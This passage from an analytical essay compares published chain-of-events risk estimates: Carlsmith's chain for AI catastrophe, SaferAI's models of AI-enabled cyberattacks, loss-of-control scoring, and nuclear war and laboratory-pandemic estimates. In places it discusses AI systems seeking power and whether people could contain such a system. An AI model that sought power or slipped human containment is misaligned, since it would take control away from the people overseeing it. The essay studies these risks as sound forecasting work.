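The project team accepts that added uncertainty makes an empty galaxy more likely, but points out that the Fermi question is about the chance of a low result, while the question about AI is about a mean. That distinction is sound for Carlsmith's chain, but it depends on three conditions that other AI models may not meet.

First, the analyst has to hold the right quantity fixed as she adds uncertainty. The project held each step's median fixed, which pulls the step's mean towards 50%, so the mean for the whole chain fell very slightly. With an extreme spread, each step's probability would be almost 0 or almost 1, with equal chances, and the mean for six steps would be 1/64, or 1.6%. (The match with the essay's figure is a coincidence.) But if Carlsmith's 65% is his considered probability for step 1, it is the mean of whatever distribution he has in mind, and describing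 his doubts in more detail shouldn't change it.

The estimates also have to be independent or properly conditional. Suppose steps 3 and 5 each have a probability of either 10% or 70%, and both depend on how competent developers and governments turn out to be. Each still averages 40%, but because they are high or low together, their product averages 25% instead of 16%. The result for Carlsmith's chain rises from 5.1% to 8.0%. An analyst who fully imagined that step 3 had happened would already have raised step 5 to 62.5%, because step 3 happening is evidence of incompetence. Carlsmith worries that people don't update this much when they work through a list of premises.

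The third condition is that there is only one chance of catastrophe. Suppose developers deploy 100 systems, each with the same probability of causing a catastrophe. If that probability is exactly 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If it is equally likely to be 0% or 2% for all of them, the average is still 1% per system, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 43%. This reduction is real and has the same cause as in the Fermi case, where billions of stars share one unknown probability. Carlsmith's chain meets the condition because its steps cover everything that happens before 2070, but a model that estimates the risk per system or per year would not.

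### What the distribution is good for

The spread can show how much an analyst would gain by learning more, even when it does not change the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units and a safeguard that prevents it costs 10. If the probability is 15%, she buys the safeguard, and further research into the size of the risk can improve on that decision only if it might move her estimate below 10%.

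Now suppose the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 29%. It still averages 15%, so without more information she still buys. If she can find out which probability is correct, she buys only if it is 29%. Her average cost falls from 10 units to 5.5, so she should be willing to pay up to 4.5 units for the answer. The essay recommends that funders use its results this way, by finding out whether the risk is high or low and preparing a strategy for each case.

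The essay also tried to identify the step most worth studying. Answers about whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power best separated its low-risk chains from its high-risk ones. Non-experts gave containment roughly a 50% chance of success, while self-described experts gave it 25%. This step accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

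However, the survey measured opinions, and a low-risk chain is a combination of optimistic answers. Research can help as the essay describes only if the disagreement reflects a fact that someone can discover before it is too late. Different people may also need different facts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the questions whose answers would most change the minds of people worried about AI and of sceptics. The worried group would learn most from progress in alignment research. The sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. For many of these questions, an answer that moved one group would not persuade the other.

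### Models that ask for a range at every step

Some newer models ask each expert for a range instead of inferring uncertainty from disagreement between experts. In 2025 researchers led by the organisation SaferAI modelled how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios with the same basic structure:

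expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a risk chain, because an attacker has to complete every stage. The experts estimated each stage assuming the previous one had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that the experts didn't need to mention any earlier stages. This is right if a stage can succeed only after all the earlier ones have. Otherwise the estimates can miss a dependence between, say, the first stage and the third.

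Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to work through one of the scenarios. For each quantity at each level of AI ability, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Each person gave about 50 sets of answers. The specialists then discussed their reasoning and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts.

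Some specialists' ranges were a better guide to their reliability than others'. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues calculated how closely the width of each person's ranges correlated with the distance between their best guesses and everyone else's. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Even a high correlation doesn't show that a person's ranges are accurate, because all nine specialists could be wrong together.

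To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, they picked one expert at random and drew every value from that expert's distributions. This avoids the main fault of the 2022 resampling, since no run combines one person's optimism about an early stage with another's pessimism about a later one. It doesn't capture links between an expert's errors at different stages, because the simulation draws that expert's values for each stage independently.

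*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, acknowledges that its model omits another link, between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers. Attacks that are more likely to succeed should attract more attackers. If the two rise together, leaving out their covariance makes the expected damage too low. The model also gives no weight to routes that its authors didn't think of, and they expect it to underestimate the risk when rare attacks cause most of the damage.

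They decided against credal networks partly because the computation can be demanding. This is true of large networks, but the bounds for the formula above are easy to find if the values can vary freely. The more likely drawback is that the resulting range would be too wide to use.

### Results from the cyber models

Expected damage rose with the AI available in October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. In the scenario that the human specialists worked on, their simulated results were so skewed that at least three-quarters of the runs gave less damage than the mean. Quoting only the median would therefore have left out much of the expected damage.

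The language model's estimates for the same scenario had a thinner tail. Its probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the specialists' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

In two scenarios, the simulations showed current AI *reducing* the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's view that AI tools can get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the no-AI baseline. For quantities without a natural upper limit, their method calculates the mean as

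(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values are the ends of the fitted distribution. With a best guess of 10 and ends of 5 and 100, the mean is about 24. If the upper end drops to 20 and the best guess stays at 10, the mean is about 11. A narrower range can therefore halve the expected damage even though nobody has changed their best guess. Here the effect of spread on the mean follows from what the experts were asked for: their most likely value, not their average.

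Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Better data might not fix this for long. According to another companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), attackers adapt to new defences, so a model built on past attacks soon goes out of date.

### Models of losing control

Recent models of losing control of AI, the subject of Carlsmith's chain, are less informative about ranges. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on several risk factors and multiplies the scores. In contained simulations, the combined score had a correlation of 0.57 with the observed risk. The score can therefore help rank systems and situations, but it isn't a probability, so a score of 0.05 doesn't mean a 5% chance of losing control.

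*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries could verify limits on AI development, uses probabilities of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a rule that caps each company's assessed risk cuts this to about 40%. The study treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also runs its model with 25%. It presents all of these figures as inputs to a scenario, not as estimates of the risk.

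## Published estimates of nuclear war built from chains of events

Analysts who estimate the risk of nuclear war have some data on the early steps, because the United States and the Soviet Union went through decades of crises and false alarms. The later steps have never happened, so their probabilities come from judgment.

### A chain that starts in Cuba

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, estimated how often nuclear deterrence would fail and lead to a full-scale war. To keep the problem manageable, he considered only one trigger, a crisis over Cuba. The handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains the four steps of the estimate.

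| Step | Estimate | Basis | Product so far, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three cases in 50 years | 6% |
| 2. It becomes a major crisis | 1/3 | One of the three did | 2% |
| 3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgment | 0.2% to 1% |
| 4. Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Judgment | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The three cases are the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and American plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe.

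The result is an interval because Hellman doesn't say that any value inside it is more plausible than another. Its endpoint ratio of 25 comes entirely from steps 3 and 4, which each have a ratio of 5.

For step 3, Hellman relied on what American officials said about the 1962 crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. That is a good reason to think 1% was too low, but the decision to discount it greatly affects the interval. Using 1% as the lower end of step 3 would have cut the lower bound for the chain to 0.002% a year and raised the endpoint ratio to 250.

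It's also unclear what the officials were estimating. If Kennedy meant full-scale nuclear war, his figure already covers step 4, and the range should be 0.2% to 1% a year. Hellman recognises this and says he included step 4 anyway to avoid seeming alarmist. But if Kennedy meant a conventional war with the Soviet Union, his figure is too high for step 3.

Hellman notes that the probabilities can be multiplied because they are conditional. The estimates for steps 3 and 4 are probably positively linked, since both depend on how well leaders can control their forces in a crisis, but a positive link doesn't change either end of the interval.

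### How uncertain are the early steps?

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, argue that Hellman should have used ranges for steps 1 and 2 as well. Three cases are a small sample, and with slightly different luck there could have been one or five.

The number of potential triggers does not by itself change the result, though. If Hellman had counted five, step 1 would have risen to 10% a year and step 2 would have fallen to 1/5, and their product would still be 2% a year, or one crisis in 50 years. Suppose an analyst ignored this link and gave step 1 a range of 2% to 10% and step 2 a range of 1/5 to 1. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give her a range of 0.4% to 10% a year, although the product stays at 2% however many triggers she counts.

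The more serious problem is that only one major crisis has occurred. Hellman says a crisis rate between 1% and 4% a year is also defensible, which would widen the final range to between 0.01% and 1%. If crises arrive at random at a constant rate, one crisis in 50 years gives a much wider 90% confidence interval for that rate, about 0.1% to 9.5% a year.

The result also depends on the year in which counting starts. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, uses two incidents, the 1962 crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, yet estimates a rate of one incident every 57 years, which is lower than Hellman's rate for crises. Graves starts counting at the 1962 crisis, so the data are a gap of 21 years between the incidents and another 36 years without a third. Starting in 1960 and counting both incidents would give about one every 30 years. Graves's final estimate is an 11% chance of nuclear war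 in 40 years, equivalent to a constant 0.3% a year.

Hellman calls the result a lower bound on the total risk because the chain leaves out every trigger except Cuba. The 0.5% is therefore the upper end for one route, not for nuclear war as a whole. Hellman has also become more pessimistic about the later steps. In *CMC at 60*, Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 would escalate to full-scale war at more than 10%, whereas steps 3 and 4 of the original chain multiply to between 1% and 25%. At one crisis every 50 years, the newer figure implies a risk of more than 0.2% a year.

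### False alarms and mistaken launches

A nuclear war could also start if one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches in response. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how likely this is between the United States and Russia. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

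In the American system, a possible sign of an attack leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators check the signal. If a different kind of sensor confirms it, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are confident that the attack is real, they hold a Missile Attack Conference with the president, who decides whether to launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler assume that Russia's system works roughly the same way.

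| Quantity | Evidence | Distribution in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences per year | 43 to 255 in the US, 1977–1983 | Equal chance of each year's count |
| Threat conferences per year | None or two in the US, 1977–1983 | 0 with probability 4/7, 2 with probability 3/7 |
| Chance per year of a US–Russia crisis | Hellman's count | Triangular from 0 to 6%, with its peak at 2% |
| Length of a crisis | Cuban missile crisis | Uniform, 13 to 30 days |
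| Chance that a threat conference becomes an attack conference | None known in the US | Uniform prior, updated on the record |
| Chance that leaders launch | No launch so far | Uniform prior, updated on the record |

The last two rows concern steps with almost no data. If something has not happened in n opportunities, a uniform prior and Bayes' rule give it an average probability of 1/(n + 2). Barrett, Baum and Hostetler knew of only one false alarm that made a leader consider an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, when Russia detected a Norwegian scientific rocket. With one opportunity and no launch, the average probability of launch is 1/3, with a 90% range from 2.5% to 78%. These figures come almost entirely from the prior, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler acknowledge that their method is better at producing a range than a best estimate.

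The study combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, so the result is a second-order distribution for the annual probability of a mistaken launch. It ran the model under two assumptions about periods without a crisis.

| In calm periods, leaders | Median | Mean | 90% range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| might launch on a false alarm | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% | 350 |
| would never do so | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% | 5,000 |

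The assumption about calm periods changes the bottom of the range by a factor of 20 but hardly affects the top. With two routes to war, the total is small only if both routes are unlikely. Without the calm-period route, the total depends only on crises, whose probability can be close to zero in the model.

Within each version, the width of the interval comes from several inputs. The most important are how many minutes leaders have to decide, how many threat conferences occur, whether the apparent attack comes from submarines (which leaves less time), and how likely leaders are to launch. The chance of a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a strike by the other country is also very uncertain, but it contributes so little to the total that its uncertainty hardly affects the width.

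### How the model handles dependence

The model uses separate probabilities for crises and calm periods because a false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis. In calm periods, two kinds of sensor have to agree before an alarm reaches the president. In a crisis, American officers would have treated the political tension itself as evidence of an attack, so a single unresolved signal could be enough.

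In the model, a crisis is under way for an average of only about 14 hours a year (a 2.7% chance of a crisis lasting 21.5 days), yet crises contribute about half of the mean risk in the version where calm periods are dangerous too. Dividing the mean risk from crises, 1% a year, by the 2.7% chance of a crisis gives an average of roughly 0.4 mistaken launches per crisis. Because the published results have only one significant digit, the figure could be from 0.2 to 0.6. Even 0.2 is near the top of Hellman's original range of 1% to 25% for escalation to full-scale war by any route. Readers who find that too high have reason to doubt the distributions for the steps without data.

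The model also links its estimates of how often threat conferences occur and how likely each one is to become an attack conference. If threat conferences are frequent, many must have passed without reaching the president, so each one is less likely to do so. For one country with a constant rate over the 37 years that the model covers, two threat conferences a year make 74 in total. Each then has an average probability of 1/76 of becoming an attack conference, which gives 2.6% a year. With one threat conference a year, the probability is 1/39 each, which also gives 2.6% a year. If the two quantities varied independently, the range would be 1.3% to 5.1% a year.

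The link means that a lower historical rate of false alarms reduces the model's estimate of risk by less than one would expect, because the military has then safely handled fewer of them. This is reasonable for someone who is unsure how many alarms there have been. Better sensors could still reduce the risk, because installing them wouldn't erase the record of alarms already handled safely.

Apart from links like this, the model assumes that its uncertain inputs are uncorrelated. It also assumes that terrorists don't time an attack to coincide with a crisis. If they did, the risk would be higher than the model's estimate.

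### Why list 14 scenarios and 60 incidents?

Hellman's chain and the false-alarm model each cover only some of the ways a nuclear war could start. Baum and colleagues set out to cover them all, with 14 scenarios in two groups. In one group, a state knows that it isn't under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. In the other, it wrongly believes that an attack has begun. The annual rate of nuclear war is then

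λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, P_T is the probability that such a threat does provoke one, and λ_F and P_F are the corresponding figures for false beliefs of being under attack. Each group is a short chain, and the results for the two groups are added together. A missing scenario therefore makes the total too low, which is why Baum and colleagues wanted a complete list.

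They also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, to show how often each scenario has begun. But they don't estimate any probabilities. That would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, and historians disagree. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered a nuclear torpedo readied during the 1962 crisis, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. By other accounts, the submarine was never close to firing. Hellman cites the same submarines as a reason to reject Bundy's 1%, so that chain also depends on which account is correct.

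Baum and colleagues point out that international tension raises all four quantities in the formula. Suppose one year in ten is tense. In a tense year, one threat arises on average, with a 2% chance of provoking a first strike. In a calm year, the figures are 0.1 threats and a 0.1% chance. The average rate of first strikes is then 0.21% a year. An analyst who averages each quantity over all the years and multiplies gets only 0.055%, because she ignores that most threats arise in tense years, when each threat is more dangerous. She would get the right answer by averaging the chance of a first strike over threats instead of over years.

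### From one year to a century

If nuclear wars start at a constant and known rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

The probability always rises with λ, so an analyst who has only an interval for λ can apply the formula to each end. Hellman's interval of 0.02% to 0.5% a year becomes 1.5% to about 32% over a 78-year lifetime.

An analyst using a second-order distribution can't compound the average annual probability. Suppose the annual probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and stays the same every year.

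| | If the annual risk is 0.1% | If it is 1.9% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in one year | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Risk in 100 years | 9.5% | 85% | 47% |

Compounding the average annual risk of 1% gives 63%. This is too high because the years share one unknown rate, like the 100 AI systems in the earlier example, so each peaceful year is evidence that the rate is low. After 50 years without a war, the probability that the rate is 1.9% falls from 50% to 29%, and the average annual risk falls from 1% to 0.62%.

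Converting in the other direction causes the opposite error. If an expert with these beliefs says "47% this century", the standard formula converts that to 0.64% a year, although the expert thinks the risk this year is 1%. Someone using the converted figure to decide on a safeguard for this year would underestimate the safeguard's value by about a third.

Compounding the false-alarm model's mean annual probability of 2% gives about 87% over a century. The model's distribution must imply a lower figure, because much of the uncertainty is about lasting features, such as how leaders respond to alarms.

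Compounding the average is correct if the rate varies randomly and independently from year to year. The real risk falls between the two cases, since tension can last for years but doesn't last forever. Hellman uses a constant rate even though the past risk was concentrated in 1962, because nobody can predict which future years will be dangerous. This is reasonable for estimating the average risk in a coming year, but it doesn't justify treating that average as a known rate for the next century.

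In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) examined three routes to nuclear war and concluded that the expected probability of such a war over the previous 66 years was above 50%. A known, constant rate would have to be above 1.05% a year to produce that probability. If the rate was uncertain, its average would have to be higher to produce the same probability.

### Can anyone estimate this at all?

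Hellman and Cerf (2021), in a pair of articles for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, took different sides on the common objection that nobody can put a number on an event that has never happened. Cerf prefers a qualitative analysis. Hellman concedes that the evidence can't distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 2%, but thinks it can rule out much larger and much smaller figures. For example, he regards 10% a year as too high because the world has survived about 60 years of nuclear deterrence.

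Sixty years without a nuclear war is evidence against a constant annual probability as high as 10%, which would give about a 0.2% chance of such a record. The chance would be 55% at 1% a year and 94% at 0.1%, so the record does little to distinguish between these two rates. Baum and colleagues add that a large nuclear war might have left few people to study the record, which makes the absence of such a war weaker evidence of safety.

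The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which the US Congress requested in its defence act for 2020, discusses a version of Hellman's approach that uses no chain. This version starts with bounds that seem obviously too wide, 1% a *day* and one in a million a year, and narrows them by factors of ten until neither end is easy to rule out. Hellman arrives at 1% a year, to within an order of magnitude. The committee found that the method deserves further study but that nobody has tested it widely.

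The National Academies committee was cautious about estimates of the overall risk. It concluded that there is little direct evidence, that the possible scenarios are numerous and depend on one another, and that the value of an overall figure for policy is unclear. It recommended representing dependence with conditional probabilities, as in Hellman's chain. It also warned that more information can increase uncertainty, for instance when analysts discover a new way for a system to fail. The news in 2002 that the Soviet submarines had carried nuclear torpedoes was such a discovery. It isn't dilation, because learning that they carried none would have made the 1962 crisis look safer.

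Scouras, in *Reflections*, likewise concludes that no single method is enough and suggests combining historical case studies, expert judgment, risk models and the theory of complex systems. Combining them could reveal errors that one method would miss. But the methods rely on much of the same evidence, including the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, so agreement between them would be weaker support than it seems.

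### Comparing safeguards

The National Academies suggest that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones. In the false-alarm model, for example, if both countries secretly took their forces off high alert half the time, and a false alarm during those periods could not lead to a launch, the risk would fall by about half. This holds whether the risk started at 0.02% or 7% a year, because the base rate cancels out of the comparison.

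The uncertainty doesn't always cancel completely. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm. The median risk would fall to about a third of its former level if false alarms in calm periods are dangerous, and to about a tenth if only those in crises are. Either way the measure looks worthwhile if it is cheap, but if it is expensive, a government still needs some idea of the absolute risk.

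A safeguard can also change the probabilities of other steps in the chain. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler mention that one country might launch a surprise attack with submarines that the other believed were far away. An analyst who lowers one probability and leaves the rest unchanged would miss this risk.

The committee's follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found few attempts within the US government to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception is a US Strategic Command tool that analysts update daily to track the risk that deterrence will fail. It is qualitative and leaves out accidental and inadvertent launches, the route to nuclear war that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled.

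The public data on that route are old. The American false-alarm counts end in 1983, and the military stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler assume that the rates haven't changed much since. They expect some of their inputs to be too high, including the chance of a crisis, but they also leave out many ways a war could start, so their overall estimate could be too high or too low. Newer counts would be an easy way to improve it if the governments were willing to publish them.

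### Nuclear war is not the same as extinction

These estimates concern different events. Baum and colleagues count any nuclear attack by one state on another, even with a single weapon. The false-alarm model estimates the probability of a mistaken launch but not the size of the resulting war. Hellman's chain ends with a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

None of these estimates gives the probability of human extinction. That would require further steps, such as smoke from burning cities cooling the climate, harvests failing for years, and survivors failing to recover. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler consider extinction possible after a large war, but the National Academies list nuclear winter among the effects that scientists don't yet understand well.

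Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the probability of extinction after a full-scale war between 0.1% and 10%. Multiplying this range by Hellman's interval gives an annual risk of extinction from such a war between 0.00002% and 0.05%. The ratio of the upper endpoint to the lower rises from 25 to 2,500. Most of the added uncertainty is about climate, farming and recovery, and the record of crises and false alarms provides no evidence about these.

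## Published estimates of laboratory-caused and engineered pandemics

Laboratories record accidental infections, so an estimate of the risk that research will start a pandemic can begin with data. As with estimates of nuclear war risk, data exist only for the early steps. In 2014 and 2015, scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about influenza research calculated the pandemic risk using the same steps, and their results differed by a factor of two billion.

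### A factor of two billion

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and gave an example of how to calculate the risk from such experiments in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014).

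They used two American records of infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. One lists 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. The other lists 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year. They put the probability that an infected worker would set off global spread at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the infection rates by this probability gives a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

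To estimate the death toll, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. In a population of 7 billion, that is 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million looks like a mistake, because the paper's lower figure for expected deaths (2,000 per laboratory-year) is consistent with 17 million.

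Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who does this kind of research, replied six weeks later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), arguing that historical rates ignore the safeguards in laboratories like his. None of the infections in the first record involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection in 70,000 person-years, counting everyone with access to the laboratories. He then divided the risk by a factor for each safeguard.

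| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per person per year | 1% | below 0.0014% | 700 |
| Extra containment and training | no adjustment | divide by 10 | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | no adjustment | divide by 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | no adjustment | divide by 5 | 5 |
| Wide spread after an infection | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% before adjustments | 1 |
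| Infected staff shed less virus | no adjustment | divide by 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | divide by 100 | 100 |
| Virus spreads less well in people | no adjustment | divide by 2 | 2 |
| **Product, per person per year** | 0.05% to 0.6% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹² | 2 billion |

Ten people have access to Fouchier's laboratory, so he expected an infection that spreads to others less than once in 33 billion years.

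Most of the factor of 700 in the first row comes from the choice of record. Dividing all 4 infections by 70,000 person-years would give 0.006%, about 175 times lower than 1%, partly because people with access may spend little time inside. Leaving out the 4 infections because they weren't viral accounts for the remaining factor of 4. Comparing whole laboratories instead, using the 0.2% figure and Fouchier's ten people, reduces the overall gap to a factor of 40 million.

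### Did either range contain the other's answer?

The top of Fouchier's range is about 170 million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Within each range, the upper end is only 12 times the lower end, because the entire width comes from the 5% to 60% estimate for wide spread, which Fouchier took from Lipsitch and Inglesby. Both sides used single numbers for everything they disagreed about. Fouchier describes his figures as upper limits, so his range could extend down to zero, but that would not bring it any closer to the other range.

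The infection rate should also have been given as a range. With 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.05% to 0.5%. Using that interval would widen Lipsitch and Inglesby's range per laboratory-year to between 0.003% and 0.3%, with the upper end more than 100 times the lower. This wider range is a more honest statement of the uncertainty, but it is still far from Fouchier's estimate.

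A committee that couldn't choose between the two sides could let each disputed factor take any value between the two sides' estimates. The risk per person per year would then be between 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and 0.6%, a range too wide for setting policy. But the committee could see what to study, since the infection rate, the reduced shedding and the quarantine together account for a factor of 7 million of the gap between the two ends.

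Fouchier's estimate is less robust than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that Fouchier is right and gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.05%. Her probability is then about 1 in 2 million, which is more than 160,000 times Fouchier's upper limit. To reach a probability as low as Fouchier's, she would have to be almost certain of every factor in the calculation.

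### One accident can bypass several safeguards

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute nearly every factor. They call the factors of 10 for containment and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They estimate from clinical data that vaccines and antivirals make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also say that adjusting the infection rate for vaccines and drugs counts the benefit twice, because many workers in the historical record already had such protection.

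They also object to how Fouchier used the record of zero viral infections. If nobody is infected in n years, the usual 95% interval for the annual rate runs from 0 to 3/n, but Fouchier used 1/n as the upper limit. Correcting this only triples the figure. The larger problem is that the 70,000 person-years include work on bacteria and work at other biosafety levels, so they greatly overstate the time people spent working with viruses at level 3.

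The objection with the largest effect on the result is that safeguard failures can be dependent. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Safeguards in the original laboratory can't protect people elsewhere, who don't know they need vaccines, drugs or quarantine. An infection that nobody notices also defeats several safeguards at once.

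If 99% of infections got the full benefit of reduced shedding and quarantine, and 1% got no benefit from either, Fouchier's two factors of 100 would cut the average risk by a factor of about 99, not 10,000. Almost all the remaining risk would come from the 1%. Multiplying the two factors is correct only if both still apply after the kind of accident most likely to cause a pandemic.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) later conceded to another critic, Lynn Klotz, that the factor of 10 needs further analysis, that vaccines aren't readily available for some types of avian influenza, and that biosafety measures can't prevent theft. He didn't see how the CDC incidents should change his numbers, since they hadn't led to infections. That is a fair point about the infection rate, but the incidents still show that material can leave a laboratory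 without its safeguards. He also rejected Klotz's 10% probability of onward spread and kept his own figure of less than 1 in 100,000.

Fouchier argued in part that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that this would also reduce the benefits of the research, because its supporters want to use the results to recognise dangerous strains in nature. If only 25% of the strains from such experiments were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but at least three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms. The risk and benefit estimates both depend on how well ferrets represent people, so combining the lowest plausible risk with the highest plausible benefit would be inconsistent.

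### Three estimates of extinction risk

A pandemic that kills millions is still far from human extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk of extinction in three ways and describes the results as rough guesses.

An informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford asked participants to estimate extinction risks directly, without a multi-step calculation. The median participant gave a 2% probability that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one.

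Another estimate starts from the research that Fouchier and his critics argued about. A 2015 report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the annual probability that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse. They multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of the world's research, and then by 1 in 10,000 for the chance that such a pandemic leads to extinction:

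(0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year

They also extrapolated from past violence using power laws, in which the share of attacks or wars that kill more than x people is x raised to a fixed negative exponent. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the exponent is −0.5, so about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. For war, the exponent is −0.41. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths in the most extreme wars, and the same 10% chance of extinction, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

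| Method | Probability of extinction per century | Endpoint ratio | What the two ends represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | 40 | Natural and engineered pandemics |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 50 | Low and high accident risk |
| Power laws | 0.005% to 0.014% | 2.8 | War and terrorism |

Only the middle row gives an uncertainty range for a single quantity. The ends of the survey's range match answers to two different questions. War and terrorism are separate routes to extinction, so their probabilities should be added, giving about 0.019% per century, rather than treated as the ends of a range.

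The middle range is also too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty about its weakest step, the 1 in 10,000 figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary. If that figure could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the ratio of the range's endpoints would rise from 50 to 500,000.

The power laws are also less precise than they look. Changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the result by a factor of about nine, because the extrapolation extends to 5 billion deaths. The attack rate is also questionable, because the formula applies to attacks that kill at least one person. Only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone among the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Gryphon Scientific lists between 1972 and 2014. Using the rate of deadly attacks would cut the terrorism estimate by a factor of about 40.

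The highest figure in the table is 12,500 times the lowest, a far wider range than any one method gives. The choice of method can also decide whether prevention is worth its cost. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the extinction risk by 1% of its value. They discounted future benefits at 5% a year, calculated the cost per year of life saved, and compared it with $100,000, a common limit per year of life for health spending in rich countries.

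| Method | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Survey | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Research accidents and misuse | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power laws | $190,000 to $500,000 |

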